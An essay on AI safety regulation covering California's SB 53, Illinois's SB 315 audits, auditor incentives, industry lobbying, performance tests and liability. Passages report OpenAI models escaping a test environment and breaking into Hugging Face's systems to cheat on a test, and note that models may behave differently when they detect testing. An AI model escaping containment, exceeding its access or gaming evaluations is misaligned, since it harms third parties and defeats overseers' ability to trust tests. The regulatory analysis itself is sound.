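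Suppose a restaurant owner writes a hygiene plan that says to call an exterminator if the cook finds mouse droppings. The cook finds some, but the owner doesn't call. He says the plan meant droppings together with a live mouse, and that he has looked and seen no mouse. He may be right on both points. But he wrote the plan, decided what it meant after the droppings were found, and did the inspection himself.

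OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it, and ran and judged the tests that determined whether it applied. This resembles the process Lauren Edelman described in employment law, except that under SB 53 the company writes the rule as well as interpreting it.

The critics haven't proved that OpenAI broke its framework. If OpenAI's reading is correct, the company drafted a promise badly but didn't ignore it. Even so, a safety plan should be clear enough that readers agree on when its safeguards apply, and the ambiguity in this one should have come to light before the first model reached the threshold.

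The dispute also counts against the claim that written frameworks are useless. OpenAI had put its commitment in writing, so outsiders could compare the release with that commitment, and the company had to explain itself. The Midas Project could have complained without SB 53, because OpenAI had published a framework long before the law required one. The law added the possibility of a fine, and OpenAI accordingly said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

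Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, found the episode especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. He summarized it as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", be honest about it, and change it when necessary. A company could have avoided the dispute by publishing a clearer and weaker framework the week before.

### What the state has disclosed

Under SB 53, only California's attorney general could have asked a court to settle what OpenAI's framework required. A representative told Fortune in February that the office was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state" but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Such confidentiality is normal at that stage, but a company's rivals, customers and critics can't tell whether the office is investigating or doing nothing, so enforcement does less to deter other companies.

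SaferAI's researchers noted that it is legally unclear what counts as violating a framework. The statute doesn't define this, so a court would have to decide. A judge might defer to a company's reasonable reading of its own framework, in which case vague drafting would protect the company. Or the judge might interpret an ambiguous promise against the company that drafted it, which would give companies a reason to write clearly.

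Starting January 1, 2027, the act requires California's Office of Emergency Services to produce a yearly report with anonymized totals for the safety incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports.

A year with no reported incidents might mean that developers were careful, that the law's definition is too narrow to catch much, or that companies failed to report. A rise could mean that the models caused more incidents or that companies got better at reporting them. As with the Massachusetts factories, the number of reports depends partly on what the law requires companies to report.

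### A second document for the regulator

In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. SaferAI chose to score the policy rather than the framework because the policy was more comprehensive.

If only the compliance document counts as the company's framework under SB 53, the attorney general probably cannot directly enforce a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company could still be liable for a misleading statement about catastrophic risk in either document.

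A hypothetical developer, Larkspur, has a working policy of withholding a model unless a filter blocks 99 percent of dangerous requests. Its compliance document says only that it will "maintain safeguards appropriate to the risk". If the filter blocks 95 percent and Larkspur releases the model anyway, it has broken its policy but perhaps not the law. A critic would call the compliance document a decoy. Larkspur's lawyers would reply that if there had been only one document, they would have deleted the 99 percent threshold from it, and the engineers would have had no target.

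Both could be right, so having a second document doesn't show that compliance is only on paper. Better evidence would be which document people use when deciding whether to release a model. If Larkspur's safety team tightens the working policy after a near miss and the compliance document is updated to match, the two are probably parts of one system. If the lawyers update the compliance document every year and the engineers have never opened it, the document is probably ceremonial.

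A simpler reason to be wary of the arrangement is that a company can leave some of its more detailed promises voluntary by keeping them in a separate document. Part of the case for SB 53 was that it would make voluntary promises binding.

### Which complaints have evidence behind them

The pollution studies make it hard to argue that planning rules are useless in general, but they don't settle whether SB 53 is useless. If xAI, for example, now publishes test results that it would otherwise have withheld, the strict form of the complaint is wrong about SB 53 too.

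Detachment has the most direct support, because observers watched operations and saw almost none of the compliance that the notes recorded. No one has published a comparable check of an AI developer, in which an outsider compares the steps in its framework with what staff did before a release. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute shows how little outsiders can settle from published documents alone.

The Massachusetts thresholds show that reported numbers can improve faster than what they measure, so it is reasonable to worry that companies will chase targets wherever a law relies on their own figures. SB 53 gives developers less of a target than most such laws because no test result counts as failing. The worry would grow if lawmakers added a pass mark.

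The evidence on false reassurance is mixed. A hospital that believed its 100 percent figure would have had no reason to look for a problem, but the air-pollution regulators seem to have been harder to fool. Nobody has tested whether officials or customers take fewer precautions because an AI company has published a framework.

The claim that paperwork diverts time from other work remains a guess, because none of these studies recorded what the factory engineers, nurses or AI researchers would otherwise have done with that time.

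## Independent audits and the objections to them

Nobody in California has the job of checking whether a frontier developer follows its safety framework. In a compliance audit, an outsider reads the company's internal records and reports whether it has obeyed the law and kept its own promises. Illinois will require such audits every year from 2028. Audits are the most developed remedy safety advocates have offered for compliance that exists only on paper, but trade groups have called the audits themselves an empty formality.

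Homewood, Williams and colleagues examined the idea in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), a year before Illinois adopted it. They argued that outside reviews could make companies more likely to follow their frameworks, and give employees, customers and governments a reason to trust them. A review could also leak secrets, cost money and damage a company's reputation. These benefits and risks depend largely on who conducts the review, what the reviewer may see and how much the public learns.

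### How an audit works in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 requires AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an auditor every year, starting in 2028. Each developer chooses and pays its own auditor. The requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028, and a developer that crosses the revenue threshold later has 90 days before it applies.

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. An accounting firm could probably qualify by bringing in engineers. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, so Larkspur can't hire a firm that owns its shares. It also can't make any part of the fee depend on the auditor's findings.

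The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including the full versions of documents that Larkspur published with redactions. Larkspur may require the auditor to read sensitive files on its premises and take no copies away, and it may restrict note-taking. These precautions reduce the risk of a leak but make it harder for anyone to check the auditor's work later.

The audit covers one section of the act, which contains the duties to write, publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor doesn't have to check them.

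If Larkspur's framework promises to withhold a model until a filter blocks 99 percent of dangerous requests, the auditor might compare the release date with the date of the filter's test results. The auditor might also ask who approved the release and whether that person had seen the results. The act leaves such methods to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices".

The auditor then writes a report on whether Larkspur has "substantially complied". The report must explain any material deviations, recommend improvements and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have the power to carry it out. It must also disclose conflicts of interest and describe the auditor's methods and the kinds of information reviewed. A rule like this might have revealed that QinetiQ, an adviser on the Nimrod safety case, approved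 it without reading the manufacturer's reports.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, Larkspur must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Larkspur makes the redactions itself, but it may remove only what it needs to for reasons listed in the act, such as protecting trade secrets and cybersecurity. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can.

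The law firm DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted audit report. But the act exempts any unredacted audit reports the state holds from public-records requests. Its drafters therefore seem to have expected the state to obtain some, but they didn't say how.

Breaking the framework can bring a penalty, but an unfavorable audit alone does not. The attorney general could, however, use the audit report to find breaches. Skipping the audit is also a violation. The act sets no penalty for an auditor who does careless work.

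### What a compliance audit can miss

Larkspur could pass this audit with a framework that protects nobody. Suppose the framework only requires the safety team to test whether the model can help with biological weapons and to "consider appropriate safeguards" before each release. The team asks the model 20 questions about making a dangerous virus, and 17 of the answers are good enough to help an amateur. The team considers adding a filter, decides that customers would find it annoying, and releases the model without one.

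The auditor finds the test results and the minutes of the meeting. Larkspur did what it had promised, so it passes.

An adequacy review would assess whether the framework would keep the risk acceptably low if Larkspur followed it. Larkspur would fail, because its framework lets it release a model no matter how badly the test goes.

Suppose a rival promises a filter that blocks 99 percent of dangerous requests but releases its model with one that blocks 96 percent. The auditor may report a material deviation, and the rival may owe a penalty, although its model is much safer than Larkspur's. The next year, the rival's lawyers might suggest that it too promise only to "consider" a filter. Audits could therefore strengthen the incentive for toothless wording that Michael Dickens worried about.

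Some supporters of SB 315 acknowledge that an audit can confirm compliance without showing that a model is safe. Scott Wisor, policy director of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, said a developer could do everything in its framework and have an evaluator confirm it, "and yet it's still a risky thing to have out in the world" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). He wants outside experts to evaluate the models' risks and judge when the models are ready for release.

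An auditor can check whether a company kept a weak promise, such as Larkspur's to have "considered" safeguards, but may be unable to do so when the promise is ambiguous. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI and its critics disagreed about what the company had promised. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required auditors to list any part of a framework that was too unclear for them to judge compliance. Under that draft, an auditor might have flagged OpenAI's wording whether or not the company had broken its promise. SB 315 has no equivalent requirement, although an auditor could raise the matter in the recommendations.

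A compliance audit is better suited to detachment, where the company has a good plan and ignores it. But in the hospital where compliance with the surgical checklist existed almost entirely on paper, an auditor who read only the patients' notes would have found nothing wrong. SB 315's instruction to assess "internal controls" could encourage auditors to examine the control system instead of the work, a habit Michael Power criticized. The auditor must also say whether the company complied, though, and a careful one would interview engineers and rerun some tests before signing.

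### When a company chooses its own auditor

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many of its most polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory normally chooses and pays a private auditor, who measures its pollution and reports it to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what would happen if factories could no longer choose their auditors.

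The two-year experiment covered 473 factories. About half, selected at random, kept the usual arrangement. At the others, the researchers assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers repeated the auditors' measurements at some of these factories, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine soot and dust from chimneys, but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' figures were just below the limit. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied.

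Factories under the new arrangement also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the typical gap between one factory's pollution and the mean. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, probably because they faced the greatest risk of penalties once the regulator received accurate figures.

Because the researchers chose the factories at random, the new arrangement very likely caused these differences. But they changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much was due to random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements or the bonus for accuracy.

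SB 315 looks much more like the arrangement that failed:

| | Usual audits in Gujarat | The experiment | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | Researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays | The factory | A central pool | The developer |
| How the fee is set | By negotiation | Fixed, with a bonus for accuracy in the second year | By negotiation, but it can't depend on the findings |
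| Does anyone repeat the auditor's checks? | Not as a rule | Yes, at random | The act doesn't require it |
| Who receives the report | The regulator | The regulator | The state and the public, with redactions |

SB 315's ban on paying for a favorable result removes only part of the problem. Suppose an auditor finds three serious violations at Larkspur. Larkspur pays the full fee, as the law requires, and hires a different firm the following year. An auditor that wants to keep the contract can anticipate this, so it has a reason to be lenient. If only ten companies in the country buy such audits, an auditor that loses one of them loses a tenth of its potential clients.

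Publishing audit reports may help to correct this. If an auditor approves Larkspur and a whistleblower later shows that the company had ignored its framework, everyone can see which firm signed the report. But an AI company's conduct is harder to recheck than a factory's emissions, because a second auditor can rerun a test on a model but can't go back and watch the meeting where executives approved it.

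Illinois could copy more of the experiment without many new administrative arrangements. SB 315 already requires each large developer to pay the state a share of the cost of administering the act. The state could collect audit fees the same way, and the emergency management agency could assign the auditors and send a second team to recheck a sample of their work. The agency would first need several qualified firms to choose from.

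### How the audit clause disappeared and came back

California's legislature passed an audit requirement in 2024 as part of SB 1047, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, mainly for reasons other than the audits. When Senator Wiener turned SB 53 into its successor the following summer, he left audits out, but the committee that reviewed the bill in July 2025 put them back.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) notes that the governor's expert group had recommended verification by outsiders, and compares relying on self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. Wiener agreed to yearly audits starting in 2030. The draft was stricter on auditors than SB 315 later became, because it forbade them to knowingly misrepresent their findings and let the state fine them up to $10,000. The committee approved the bill 9 to 0 despite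 renewed objections from the technology industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025).

The audit requirement was in the bill for less than two months. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an official analysis of the version dated September 5, lists the requirement's removal first among recent amendments but doesn't include who asked for it.

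The best evidence comes from a committee hearing on September 11, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Wiener said he had worked on the changes with "stakeholders including the administration", meaning Newsom's. Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, also credited negotiations with the administration and stakeholders. Wiener went through the main amendments one by one but didn't mention the audits. Neither did Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee that had added them.

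The official record therefore shows when the clause was removed and that the governor's office took part in the negotiations, but not who wanted it removed. Technology companies are obvious suspects because they had objected to the stronger bill. But the trade groups' letter that the committee printed in July was about a draft without audits, and the part of their September letter that the legislature printed doesn't mention audits either.

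Accounts differ on the audit requirement in New York's RAISE Act. The bill originally required yearly audits. The California committee wrote in July 2025 that the version New York's legislature had just passed still required them. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says that New York passed the requirement and then quietly removed it after months of negotiations under heavy industry influence. Dougherty describes a requirement for a single audit when a company first became large enough to qualify.

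MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025), published in the month of the vote, is the most detailed account and probably the right one. It lists the four main duties in the original bill and reports that amendments removed the audits and the whistleblower protections before the legislature passed the bill. There had been concerns about the audits' cost and effectiveness, but MultiState doesn't say who raised them. If this account is correct, lobbying of Governor Hochul can't explain the loss of the audits, because they were removed before the bill reached her.

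The clause stayed in the Illinois bill, SB 315. The Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

### The objection that nobody can do the audits

The trade groups that opposed SB 315 objected mainly to its audits. Bos (2026), in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, argued against them on behalf of NetChoice, whose members are technology companies. The bill required auditors to follow generally accepted standards, but nobody had written any for frontier AI safety. No state licensed such auditors, and no recognized body certified them. She argued that the audit would become "theater", creating an appearance of accountability without a real ability to judge compliance.

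A week later, Bos asked Governor Pritzker to veto the bill or at least remove the audit requirement. She wrote that companies would have to find "non-existent auditors" for audits that nobody had defined, or face penalties of up to $3 million. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which had opposed SB 53, also requested a veto. Its *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) warned that audits without a trusted framework could become "process for process's sake". TechNet told a Senate committee that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Chamber of Progress also called the audit requirement premature, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

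Part of this objection is sound. Standards for financial audits specify how an accountant should choose which invoices to examine, what counts as good evidence and how large an error has to be before it matters. SB 315's auditors have no such guidance. If Larkspur releases twelve models in a year, the act doesn't specify whether the auditor should examine all twelve or two. If Larkspur skipped one promised test out of fifty, auditors might disagree about whether it had substantially complied.

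NetChoice made claims that the bill's text does not support. Bos wrote that the bill contained no standards for what audits should assess, but the bill requires auditors to assess compliance with the section on frameworks, which includes the duty to follow the company's own framework. Her testimony also objected to a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk and to a definition of risks to children. Neither appears among the duties in the bill that the Senate had passed five days before her testimony, and her letter to the governor dropped both objections.

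The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, which supported the audits, answered the objections by arguing that SB 315's audit requirement is modest. Experts still disagree about how to measure whether a model is safe, but an auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised without settling that question. The center acknowledged that auditors can't do much with vague commitments, such as a statement that a company "may" seek outside advice. It suggested that the state's emergency management agency publish nonbinding guidance on what makes an audit adequate.

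Supporters also expect that requiring audits will produce enough auditors to do them. A firm has little reason to train staff for a service that nobody has to buy, but it can hire them in 2027 if several of the world's richest technology companies must buy audits every year from 2028. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made the same argument in 2025, when it said that encouraging new markets that serve the public is a core function of government.

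But California planned to allow about four years for this, while Illinois allowed almost 18 months from the governor's signature. Some of the missing structure may be in place in time. In 2026, Newsom signed a law creating a public registry of AI auditors. Another California bill, on a state commission for AI safety standards, had passed the Senate 31 to 7 when an Assembly committee took it up in July, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). A draft federal bill that provides for audits and preempts state laws would have the national government license the auditors.

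Gujarat's experience suggests that Illinois could have the auditors it needs by 2028 and still get poor audits. Gujarat's audit requirement created a market in which factories easily found auditors, but those auditors had an incentive to report that factories complied.

A company that honestly tried but found no qualified firm could also face a penalty. The act contains no exception for this situation, although the amount must depend on the violation's severity and a court might well set it low. Legislators could add an exception without weakening the duty for other companies.

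### Were the critics consistent?

Several of these groups had objected to paperwork in 2025. They also opposed audits, even though an audit checks what a company does with its documents and so might seem to address their objection.

| Group | On SB 53 in 2025 | On SB 315 in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chamber of Progress | Opposed it as penalizing missing paperwork and lacking clear standards | Opposed it as premature without auditors, methods or standards |
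| CCIA | Opposed it unless amended; objected to fines for a "paperwork error" | Asked for a veto; wanted a study before any audit duty |
| TechNet | Opposed it unless amended, in the same letter as CCIA | Objected to subjective audits without national standards |
| NetChoice | Not among the opponents listed by the Assembly committee | Asked for a veto, or for the removal of the audits |

Read charitably, the two positions are consistent. If a restaurant's hygiene plan is worthless, paying somebody to confirm that the owner follows it adds expense without making the kitchen any cleaner. Chamber of Progress had already complained in 2025 about the lack of clear standards, so it didn't invent that objection for Illinois. People with a better record of supporting regulation share part of the worry. Holden Karnofsky, for example, was wary of requiring outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports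 while so few organizations could do them well.

As an alternative, CCIA asked Illinois to copy Virginia, which had ordered a state department to study whether independent organizations could verify the safety of AI systems. The study covers the available measurements and standards, what oversight would cost, and whether the state could license the verifiers. Such a study would help answer the objection, although a group that wanted no audits at all might also ask for one to gain time.

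On the uncharitable reading, these groups would have opposed any enforceable rule. Chamber of Progress had also asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, which tied its heaviest penalties to harm. It then opposed a bill based on documents and another that added verification. Industry associations also opposed a California bill to enroll AI auditors and publish a list of them, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. That bill would have supplied part of the missing structure. The committee named only one of the associations, TechCA, so this isn't evidence against the four groups in the table.

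In 2025, CCIA and TechNet themselves joined the California Chamber of Commerce in asking the state to focus enforcement on "material failures to comply" instead of technical errors. SB 315 makes a similar distinction by requiring auditors to report whether a company substantially complied and to describe its material deviations. An audit could have protected a company that filed one form late but kept all its important promises.

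The same coalition had asked California to let companies describe their safeguards with "a level of generality" so as not to help attackers, which is a reasonable motive. But the more general a framework is, the more subjective an audit of it becomes, and TechNet complained about that subjectivity in 2026. SB 315's rules on access and redaction would let a company avoid the conflict by keeping a detailed version confidential and showing it to the auditor.

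California dropped the audits from its bill, but that wasn't enough to win the support of several industry groups. At the September 2025 hearing, the California Chamber of Commerce thanked Wiener for his work but still opposed the bill unless he amended it further. TechNet, CCIA and Chamber of Progress took the same position. The groups had other objections, including the size of the penalties, so this doesn't show that they would have rejected every possible law.

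The letters about Illinois differ in a similar way. CCIA's letter objected only to the audits but asked the governor to veto the whole bill. NetChoice offered to settle for removing the audit clause. It also has no stated position on SB 53 to compare, so there is little basis for calling it inconsistent.

The record on CCIA and TechNet fits the uncharitable reading somewhat better. Both identified a real problem with the audits, but CCIA used it to argue against the entire law, and neither proposed a standard that an auditor could apply. Their response to a bill with licensed auditors and written standards would be a much better test of which reading is right.

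### The developers that supported audits

OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315 in the Illinois legislature, and Anthropic sent representatives to the signing. They are among the few companies that will have to hire the auditors, so their support weakens the claim that nobody could comply.

OpenAI's position on state rules changed considerably. In August 2025, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, asked California to accept federal or European commitments in place of the state's own rules. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, from July 2026, Lehane (2026) listed independent audits among the core elements that states should adopt and praised Illinois for requiring them.

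His support had limits. He warned that further additions by states could cause "policy creep" and take money and staff away from safety. He also thought states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. That position would allow a compliance audit like Illinois's, but probably not a state review of whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough.

About five weeks later, on August 21, OpenAI proposed that California amend SB 53 to require companies to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

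OpenAI had a recent reason to care about this. In July, two of its models had escaped from a secure test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, reportedly to find information that would help them cheat on a test. Under SB 53, a company might not have to report such an intrusion unless somebody was hurt.

The request may also have served OpenAI's commercial interests. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that expensive monitoring could create a "moat" that protects established developers from smaller competitors. A year earlier, OpenAI had made a similar argument against state rules, warning Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs that young companies often couldn't. Supporting stricter rules could also reassure regulators and investors after the break-in.

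The new duties would do little at first to shield large companies from smaller rivals if they applied only to companies above SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million. Kimura's concern would be more serious if legislators later extended them to smaller companies. OpenAI also has a reason to want its large rivals covered. It said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a rival without them could work faster and more cheaply. Anthropic made a similar point in 2025, when it argued that SB 53 would stop competition from weakening safety programs.

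Kimura thought the request could both protect OpenAI's position and be necessary for safety. Legislators can judge the proposal without deciding which motive mattered more. Monitoring would have to detect incidents like the one at Hugging Face early enough for staff to stop them, and California would need a way to tell whether a company's monitoring worked.

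## Performance tests, duties of care and liability

A compliance audit can confirm that a frontier developer kept its promises, but a developer that promised little will pass easily. Lawmakers could instead regulate results, by requiring a model or safeguard to pass a performance test before release or by imposing liability for harm afterward. They could also impose a duty of care, which requires the developer to take reasonable precautions and leaves a court or agency to decide which ones were reasonable.

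Some people on both sides of the argument over paperwork want rules of this kind. Dean Ball, a critic of paperwork, has called for quantitative standards, which points toward performance tests. The Chamber of Progress analyst, another critic, used the phrase "tangible harm", which points toward liability. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups urged Senate leaders to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. A week earlier, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), OpenAI's Chris Lehane had called for common tests and "shared safety bars" for deciding when development should slow or stop.

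### What a pass mark would require

A health inspector can test a kitchen counter by swabbing it because scientists know roughly how many bacteria make people ill, but nobody has a comparable number for an AI model.

Suppose a law required the hypothetical developer Larkspur to show that its filter blocks 99 percent of requests for help with dangerous viruses. Somebody would have to write the requests, decide which answers count as dangerous, and choose which version of the model to test. The law would also need to specify how hard testers should try to get around the filter, because a team with a month might find a phrase that defeats it every time, even if a tester with one afternoon found nothing.

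The 99 percent figure could also mislead people. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, someone who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one dangerous answer. But one answer may be useless to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. The same score could be far too lenient or needlessly strict, depending on how much the answers help.

Experts disagree about that. Anthropic ran a randomized trial and remained unsure how much its models helped people make certain weapons. Loss of control is even harder to measure, and OpenAI admitted during the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy.

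Some dangers are easier to test. Evaluators can build a practice network and see whether a model breaks into it, or hire professional hackers to try to steal a developer's model weights. A pass mark makes more sense for these dangers because the test resembles the event people fear. Passing still wouldn't prove much about a stronger attacker. If the hired hackers fail to steal the weights in two weeks, a foreign intelligence agency might still succeed in a year.

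### How Volkswagen passed its emissions tests

Volkswagen cheated on car exhaust tests even though exhaust limits have most of what AI tests lack. Regulators agree on what to measure, instruments measure it accurately, and a car that exceeds the limit fails.

American regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, using a published sequence of speeds. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the emissions controls fully during a test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen installed such software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

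Researchers at West Virginia University found the problem by putting portable instruments in three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Their results, published in 2014, showed that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a repair that did little. It confessed in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 models.

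The laboratory tests accurately measured how the cars behaved in the laboratory, not how they behaved on the road. Volkswagen had come to treat the test as a box to tick. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so one company's cheating doesn't show that emissions limits are useless.

Paperwork also helped the regulators. Manufacturers had to list any device that changed how the emissions controls worked, and Volkswagen had left this software off its applications, which was itself a violation. Without that duty, Volkswagen could more easily have argued that the software was a legitimate way to protect the engine.

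Regulators responded by making the tests harder to predict. The US Environmental Protection Agency announced that it would add undisclosed driving conditions, and the European Union began requiring tests on real roads. An AI regulator could similarly use questions developers haven't seen and, after release, retest the version customers use.

AI models can also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, even if no engineer intended it. Unpredictable tests would make cheating harder, but a developer that can't see the questions can't easily tell whether it will pass, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the test is fair.

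### Why a clean record proves little

Lawmakers could avoid choosing a test by waiting to see which developers cause harm, but catastrophes are expected to be so rare that their absence is weak evidence of safety. Waiting works fairly well for restaurants, because a dirty kitchen serving hundreds of meals a day will probably make somebody ill before long.

Suppose ten models each operate for a year without a catastrophe, and assume that these ten model-years are independent and equally risky. If the annual probability of a catastrophe is *p*, the chance of ten clean years is (1 − *p*)^10. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest risk that the record can't rule out at 95 percent confidence:

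*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Ten quiet years therefore can't rule out a risk as high as about 26 percent a year, though the true risk may be far lower. Ruling out a risk above one in a thousand would take about 3,000 model-years.

The real evidence would be weaker still. Models from the same developer may share a flaw, so their records aren't independent. Next year's model will probably also be more capable than this year's, so this year's record is a poor guide to how it will perform.

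This affects any plan to judge safety by its results. Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification of AI, wants verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes". But a careless verifier could approve ten dangerous models without any of them causing an accident.

Regulators can learn more from smaller incidents. If they counted how often models break into outside computer systems, they might notice within months that one developer is doing worse than its rivals. They would still have to guess how often such a break-in could lead to a catastrophe, and companies would have a reason to overlook or reclassify incidents.

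### Who pays for a $100 billion accident?

Liability can change a developer's behavior even if no accident happens. A company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to adopt any safeguard that costs less than the harm it prevents. The legislature doesn't have to know which safeguards those are, which is liability's main attraction for people who dislike paperwork.

Liability depends on the company being able to pay. Suppose Larkspur has $10 billion in assets, and its model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The total expected loss is $100 million a year. But Larkspur can't lose more than its $10 billion, so its expected loss is at most $10 million a year, and the public bears at least $90 million.

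Suppose a safeguard costing $50 million a year would eliminate the risk. If Larkspur bought it, society as a whole would gain $50 million a year, but Larkspur would lose $40 million. Larkspur would therefore have a financial reason to skip the safeguard even if the liability rule were perfectly enforced.

The $10 million is also a maximum, because victims might fail to prove that the model caused their losses. If a terrorist used Larkspur's model, two textbooks and a rival's model, a court would struggle to divide the blame. A company worth $1 trillion could pay for this accident, but no company could pay for the worst ones that safety researchers worry about.

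Liability works better for accidents that a company can afford. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). OpenAI's models took such an action when they broke into Hugging Face's systems. The cause of a break-in like that is fairly easy to trace, and OpenAI can easily pay the cost. If the weakness that allowed it could later allow something worse, having to pay for the small accident gives the company a reason to fix that weakness early.

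The law professor Gabriel Weil goes further, proposing that courts add punitive damages when a harmful incident shows that a developer also risked a disaster too large to insure. For example, if a $5 million break-in carried a one-in-10,000 chance of a $100 billion catastrophe, a court could add $10 million for the risk. The developer would then pay before the catastrophe, while it still has the money. But the jury would have to estimate the one-in-10,000 chance, and experts can't agree on such numbers.

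The industry groups that complained about paperwork have mostly resisted liability, as they did during the fight over SB 1047. Another House draft would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

### What insurance could and couldn't repair

A law could require Larkspur to buy insurance for the full $100 billion. An insurer that judged the risk correctly would charge at least $100 million a year, so Larkspur would have to take account of the public's loss as well as its own. If the $50 million safeguard eliminated the risk and therefore the premium, Larkspur would save money by installing it.

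That requires an insurer able to pay $100 billion. One AI accident might also lead to claims against many policies at once, which is what insurers most want to avoid. If Larkspur could find only $30 billion of cover, it still wouldn't pay for the safeguard, because it would face at most $40 million of the expected loss, $30 million through the premium and $10 million through its own assets.

Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American nuclear reactor operators buy private insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a shared pool. Together these cover roughly $16 billion in damage. The law caps the operators' liability at about that amount, and Congress decides what to do about any further damage.

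The insurer must also be able to tell a careful developer from a careless one, because if it charged both the same premium, neither would save money by being careful. It has no history of AI catastrophes to work from, and a few years without an incident are weak evidence of care. A sensible insurer would therefore ask for test results, security plans and incident records before setting a price. Larkspur might end up writing much the same documents for its insurer that SB 53 requires it to write for the public.

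An insurance payout can't bring back people who have died, and a policy is useless after a disaster that leaves nobody to make a claim. For risks of that size, insurance can help only before the accident, through the premium and the insurer's conditions.

### How a court would judge reasonable care

A duty of care can apply even if nobody knows which safeguard is best. The developer has to choose its precautions with reasonable care, and somebody else can later disagree with the choice.

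The American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. A person is careless if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. In Larkspur's case, the $50 million safeguard costs less than the $100 million expected loss, so leaving it out is careless. Unlike the liability calculation, the formula doesn't depend on what Larkspur owns, although an insolvent company still couldn't pay the damages.

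The outcome depends on the probability. If Larkspur's experts put the risk at one in 10,000, the expected loss falls to $10 million and the company can reasonably omit the safeguard. The judge would have to decide which experts to believe about an event that may never have happened.

Judges also consider what other companies do, but they don't have to accept it as good enough. In 1932, Hand's court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried such radios at the time, but Hand wrote that a whole industry might have been too slow to adopt a new precaution. A developer whose safety framework was as weak as everyone else's could lose in court for the same reason.

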